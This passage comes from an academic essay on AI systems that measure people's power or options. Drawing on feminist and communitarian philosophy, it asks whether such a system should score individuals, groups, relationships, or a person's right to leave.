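The couple's score is the same whether the husband decides everything or they share control. The separate scores also add up to 3 bits in every row, so keeping them is not enough if the designer only adds them up. To rank the arrangements, a designer needs both a score for each spouse and an aversion to inequality. The gap between the arrangements is wider with Heitzig and Potham's own measure of individual power, which treats each spouse's wishes as random from the other's point of view. Under that measure, aggregate power is −3.02 when the husband decides everything and −0.83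 when they share control.

Nobody proposes to score only the couple, as a defender of group scores can point out. Heitzig and Potham's footnote on collective power, for example, would count single persons as groups of one. But this reply concedes the need for individual scores, since those are the scores that reveal the husband's control.

Okin's argument supports scoring each person separately better than it supports deriving everything from those scores. She compares people who live together, as pro-WEAI does when it checks for parity within a household, and the axiom of Individualism rules out that comparison. Someone persuaded by Okin would want to keep a score for each spouse and also record that the two are married.

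### Communities people did not choose

Friedman agrees with Sandel and MacIntyre that nobody starts out as a self without ties. In *Feminism and modern friendship* (1989), she objects to the communities they take as models, such as families and neighbourhoods, because these have often subordinated women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes MacIntyre's ideal as a close local community whose members simply take on the roles society gives them. A girl who gets her sense of identity from such a community may come to see obedience as part of who she is.

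Friedman puts more trust in friendships and other ties that people choose. Friends often support a person whose family can't tolerate the way she lives. Suppose a village runs its harvest, school and church very well but would shun any openly gay man. The village's joint score could be high while a gay villager's own score was low. His best chance might be a circle of friends in a city, but that circle can't be scored because it doesn't yet exist as a group.

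The contrast between chosen and unchosen communities is a little too neat, because women have also organised for better housing and schools in neighbourhoods where they happened to live. But Friedman's warning still applies to an AI system designed to strengthen communities. Without information about each member, its designer can't know whether strengthening a group helps the people in it.

### What each person has at stake

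Ethical individualists defend individual scores more generally, arguing that a system has left nothing out once it has counted each person's gains and losses. Nussbaum thinks counting each person separately is especially important for women whose traditions have denied that they are separate persons. Such a woman has reason to insist that "my pain is not wiped out by someone else's satisfaction".

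Keeping a score for each person does not by itself respect that claim. Other people's gains can still outweigh the loss of her last choice unless the designer chooses a high ξ or sets a firm limit on what anyone may lose.

The scores may also miss some of a person's interests. The wife may care less about which town they live in than about whether her husband consults her. Her wish to be consulted is an individual interest, but a list of towns and jobs leaves it out because it concerns how he treats her. Ethical individualism therefore gives us good reason to consider each person, but little reason to look only at her options.

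### Judging relationships from outside

An AI system that protects good relationships has to judge which ones are good. Measuring how much two people influence each other won't settle this, so designers would have to define a good marriage or a good religious upbringing. The system would then apply their definition to people who may not share it.

*Varied Moral World*, Parekh's reply to Okin, describes outsiders misjudging Muslim girls who wore a headscarf at school. Some girls in France and the Netherlands freely chose to wear it, but many French feminists saw it as a symbol of subordination. According to Parekh, the girls wore it partly to reassure conservative parents that school would not corrupt them, and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. If he is right, a program trained on the feminists' judgements would have classified some of these families as oppressive when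 the girls were negotiating with them quite skilfully.

The next danger is that the system could respond to a bad score with paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as a barrier to unchecked paternalism. But a system that gave the girls' families low ratings might discourage contact with their parents for the girls' own good, which is close to the interference Khader fears.

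To score relationships, the system would also have to watch them. It might need to know who gives way in arguments, who hides purchases and who has stopped phoning her sister. Heitzig and Potham's approach seems less intrusive because they expect to be able to draw up the lists of goals from statistics about what people in general want, without data about a particular person's possible goals. But the robot also has to predict how each person would behave, and predicting the Deferential Wife's behavior accurately would require knowing a lot about her marriage.

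*Gender, Choice and Partiality* (2006) explains that liberals have traditionally dealt with this danger by keeping the state out of family life except where rights are clearly violated, as in physical abuse. Okin, borrowing from the legal scholar Frances Olsen, replies that laws already settle who may marry, who inherits and who supports the children after a divorce, so a state always intervenes in families and can choose only how. Similarly, a designer who ignores relationships still affects them, in a way that favours people with few ties. For example, an assistant that counts only its user's separate options may keep filling her Friday evenings with paid work, although that is when her family eats together.

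Olsen's reply shows that neither policy is neutral, but not that they are equally risky. A family can complain about lost Friday dinners, but it may never find out that a system has rated it as oppressive.

Okin's proposals suggest a way to influence relationships without rating them. When one spouse earns and the other does most of the unpaid work, Okin would divide the earner's pay equally between them. After a divorce, she would require both households to have the same standard of living. These rules would change the balance of power in many marriages without requiring any official or program to decide whether a particular marriage was good.

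### Who draws the groups

Another problem with group scores is that whoever chooses the groups can decide the result. Calhoun (1998) says in *The public good as a social and cultural project* that communitarians often neglect to ask "Which public? and Whose good?" and too easily assume that a community is a single unit.

Suppose a robot can offer a village hall to either the council of twelve men or a savings club of twelve women. Whichever group gets the hall gains 1 bit. If the designer has listed the council but not the club, the robot will offer the hall to the council, and the calculation will not show that anyone lost out.

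Counting several overlapping groups gives more influence to people who belong to more of them. If the list includes only the council and the club, the two offers are equally good. But it may also include the church board and the football team, which are made up of the same twelve men and could use the hall too. The men's groups would then gain 3 bits in total and the women's only 1.

The designer could instead let people name their own groups. This would help the women, but twelve men exploiting the rule could name 4,083 different groups of two or more. To prevent that, the designer could give each villager one unit of weight to divide among the groups they name. Twelve men and twelve women would then have the same total weight however many groups they named. This seems the fairest of the solutions, and it requires the designer to count individual people before giving any weight to groups.

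Letting people name the groups that receive their weight would not help everyone. A wife who is afraid of her husband's family may name it as her only group, and her unit of weight would then go to the people who control her. Keeping her choice secret would reduce the pressure on her, although she might still think she ought to name them.

### Three ways to combine persons and groups

One design sets a minimum level of individual power for each person and lets the system increase group power only if nobody falls below it. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka defends a related idea for cultural minorities. According to Halley's *Culture Constrains*, he argues that a group can protect itself from outsiders without necessarily threatening its members' autonomy. Halley thinks the problems with cultural rights go much deeper. Protection from outsiders can restrict members too. A rule against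 selling a minority's land to outsiders helps the group keep its territory, but it may stop a woman from selling her plot to pay for a new life elsewhere.

A minimum of 1 bit for each spouse prevents the husband from deciding everything. But it gives the system no reason to prefer equal control to giving him 2 bits and her 1, since the couple's joint score is the same. Nor does it answer the objection about who defines the groups.

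A minimum can also be too strict. If it were 1.5 bits, the robot could not leave all the care of the frail mother to her daughter, even if the daughter wanted to do it, because the daughter would then have only 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham consider a similar limit, under which the whole population's long-term power may not fall below its starting level, and warn that it might be impossible to satisfy. A minimum for each person could also be impossible to satisfy, since someone gravely ill may stay below it whatever the robot does.

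Another design keeps only individual scores but adds relational goals to each person's list, such as "we decide together where to live", and weights the goals by what people say they want. Nobody has to draw up a list of groups, and a wife whose husband consults her would score higher than one whose husband doesn't. The objection about joint ability remains, because Ana's and Ben's scores would still be the same with the working lamp as with the broken one unless the robot also modelled them as partners. The weights also bring back the problem of the Deferential Wife, who may want nothing her husband would mind.

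In the last design, the system shows people their separate and joint scores and lets them discuss what to do, much as Tang and Green propose for communities. It doesn't maximise any score. This deals best with paternalism, because a low score for a relationship is only information for the people in it. But the result depends on who feels able to speak. The wife may not contradict her husband while he is in the room, although someone could first ask each of them separately. People also can't discuss the thousands of small choices an AI system makes every day. Somebody has to set defaults for those, and choosing them brings back many of the same disagreements.

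### The right to leave

The right to leave a relationship is a useful test of all three designs. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argues that anyone who defends group rights on liberal grounds must accept that an individual's right to leave "trumps any group right". The right also matters to people who stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that husbands can often leave a marriage more easily than wives can, which gives them more bargaining power while it lasts.

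Philosophers disagree about what the right to leave a group requires. Kukathas holds that people are free to leave as long as nobody stops them. Okin thinks they also need a realistic ability to leave, which girls and women often lack. She points out that nobody chooses the family she is born into, unlike a university or a church, and that even an amicable divorce is much harder than graduating.

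*Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) gives two examples from the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some young men used their right to leave voluntarily but had little help afterwards, and many of them went through unemployment, drug abuse and other difficulties. Later, after allegations of forced underage marriage and child abuse, officials removed 439 children and young women by force from the sect's ranch in Texas, in some cases against the women's stated wishes.

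Ben-Porath recommends keeping a limited right to leave a community and adding what she calls entrance paths, which help adults find work, companionship and a place in civic life after they leave. Entrance paths reduce the need to intervene inside the community. Based on this idea, a designer could measure a person's right to leave by estimating what she could do a year after leaving, as well as whether anyone would stop her from going.

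A guaranteed minimum of power can fail to protect a person's right to leave a relationship. A wife may have 1 bit of power while she stays married and none if she leaves, because her home and income both depend on her husband. The designer would have to apply the minimum to her life after leaving as well. A group score for the couple is worse if it depends on goals they can reach only by living together. The score falls when they separate, so the system has a reason to keep her in the marriage. The designer could ignore such losses when people separate by choice, but to protect a right to leave, the exception must apply even when only one of them wants to separate.

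With relational goals, leaving is just one more goal for the wife. If she has eight attainable goals and loses only that one, her individual power drops from 3 bits to 2.81. Forbidding the system from taking away her ability to leave would protect her much better than treating leaving as a goal.

Discussion has a different weakness, because someone who can't leave has little to bargain with. She needs a way out before the discussion starts. She may also need to keep her plans secret, so an assistant that serves the whole household must not tell her husband that she has been looking at flats. This secrecy is easier to guarantee if the designer treats her as a separate user with her own interests, as keeping a separate score for her also does.

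The test should not require that people lose nothing by leaving. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy's view that a culture anyone could leave without losing anything would not be a culture, and a father who leaves a marriage still owes his children support. The test is also limited because some people, such as a toddler or Kittay's daughter Sesha, can't leave at all. They need someone who can remove a bad carer on their behalf. The daughter who looks after her frail mother has a right to leave too, but she may not feel able to use it unless somebody else is ready to take over.
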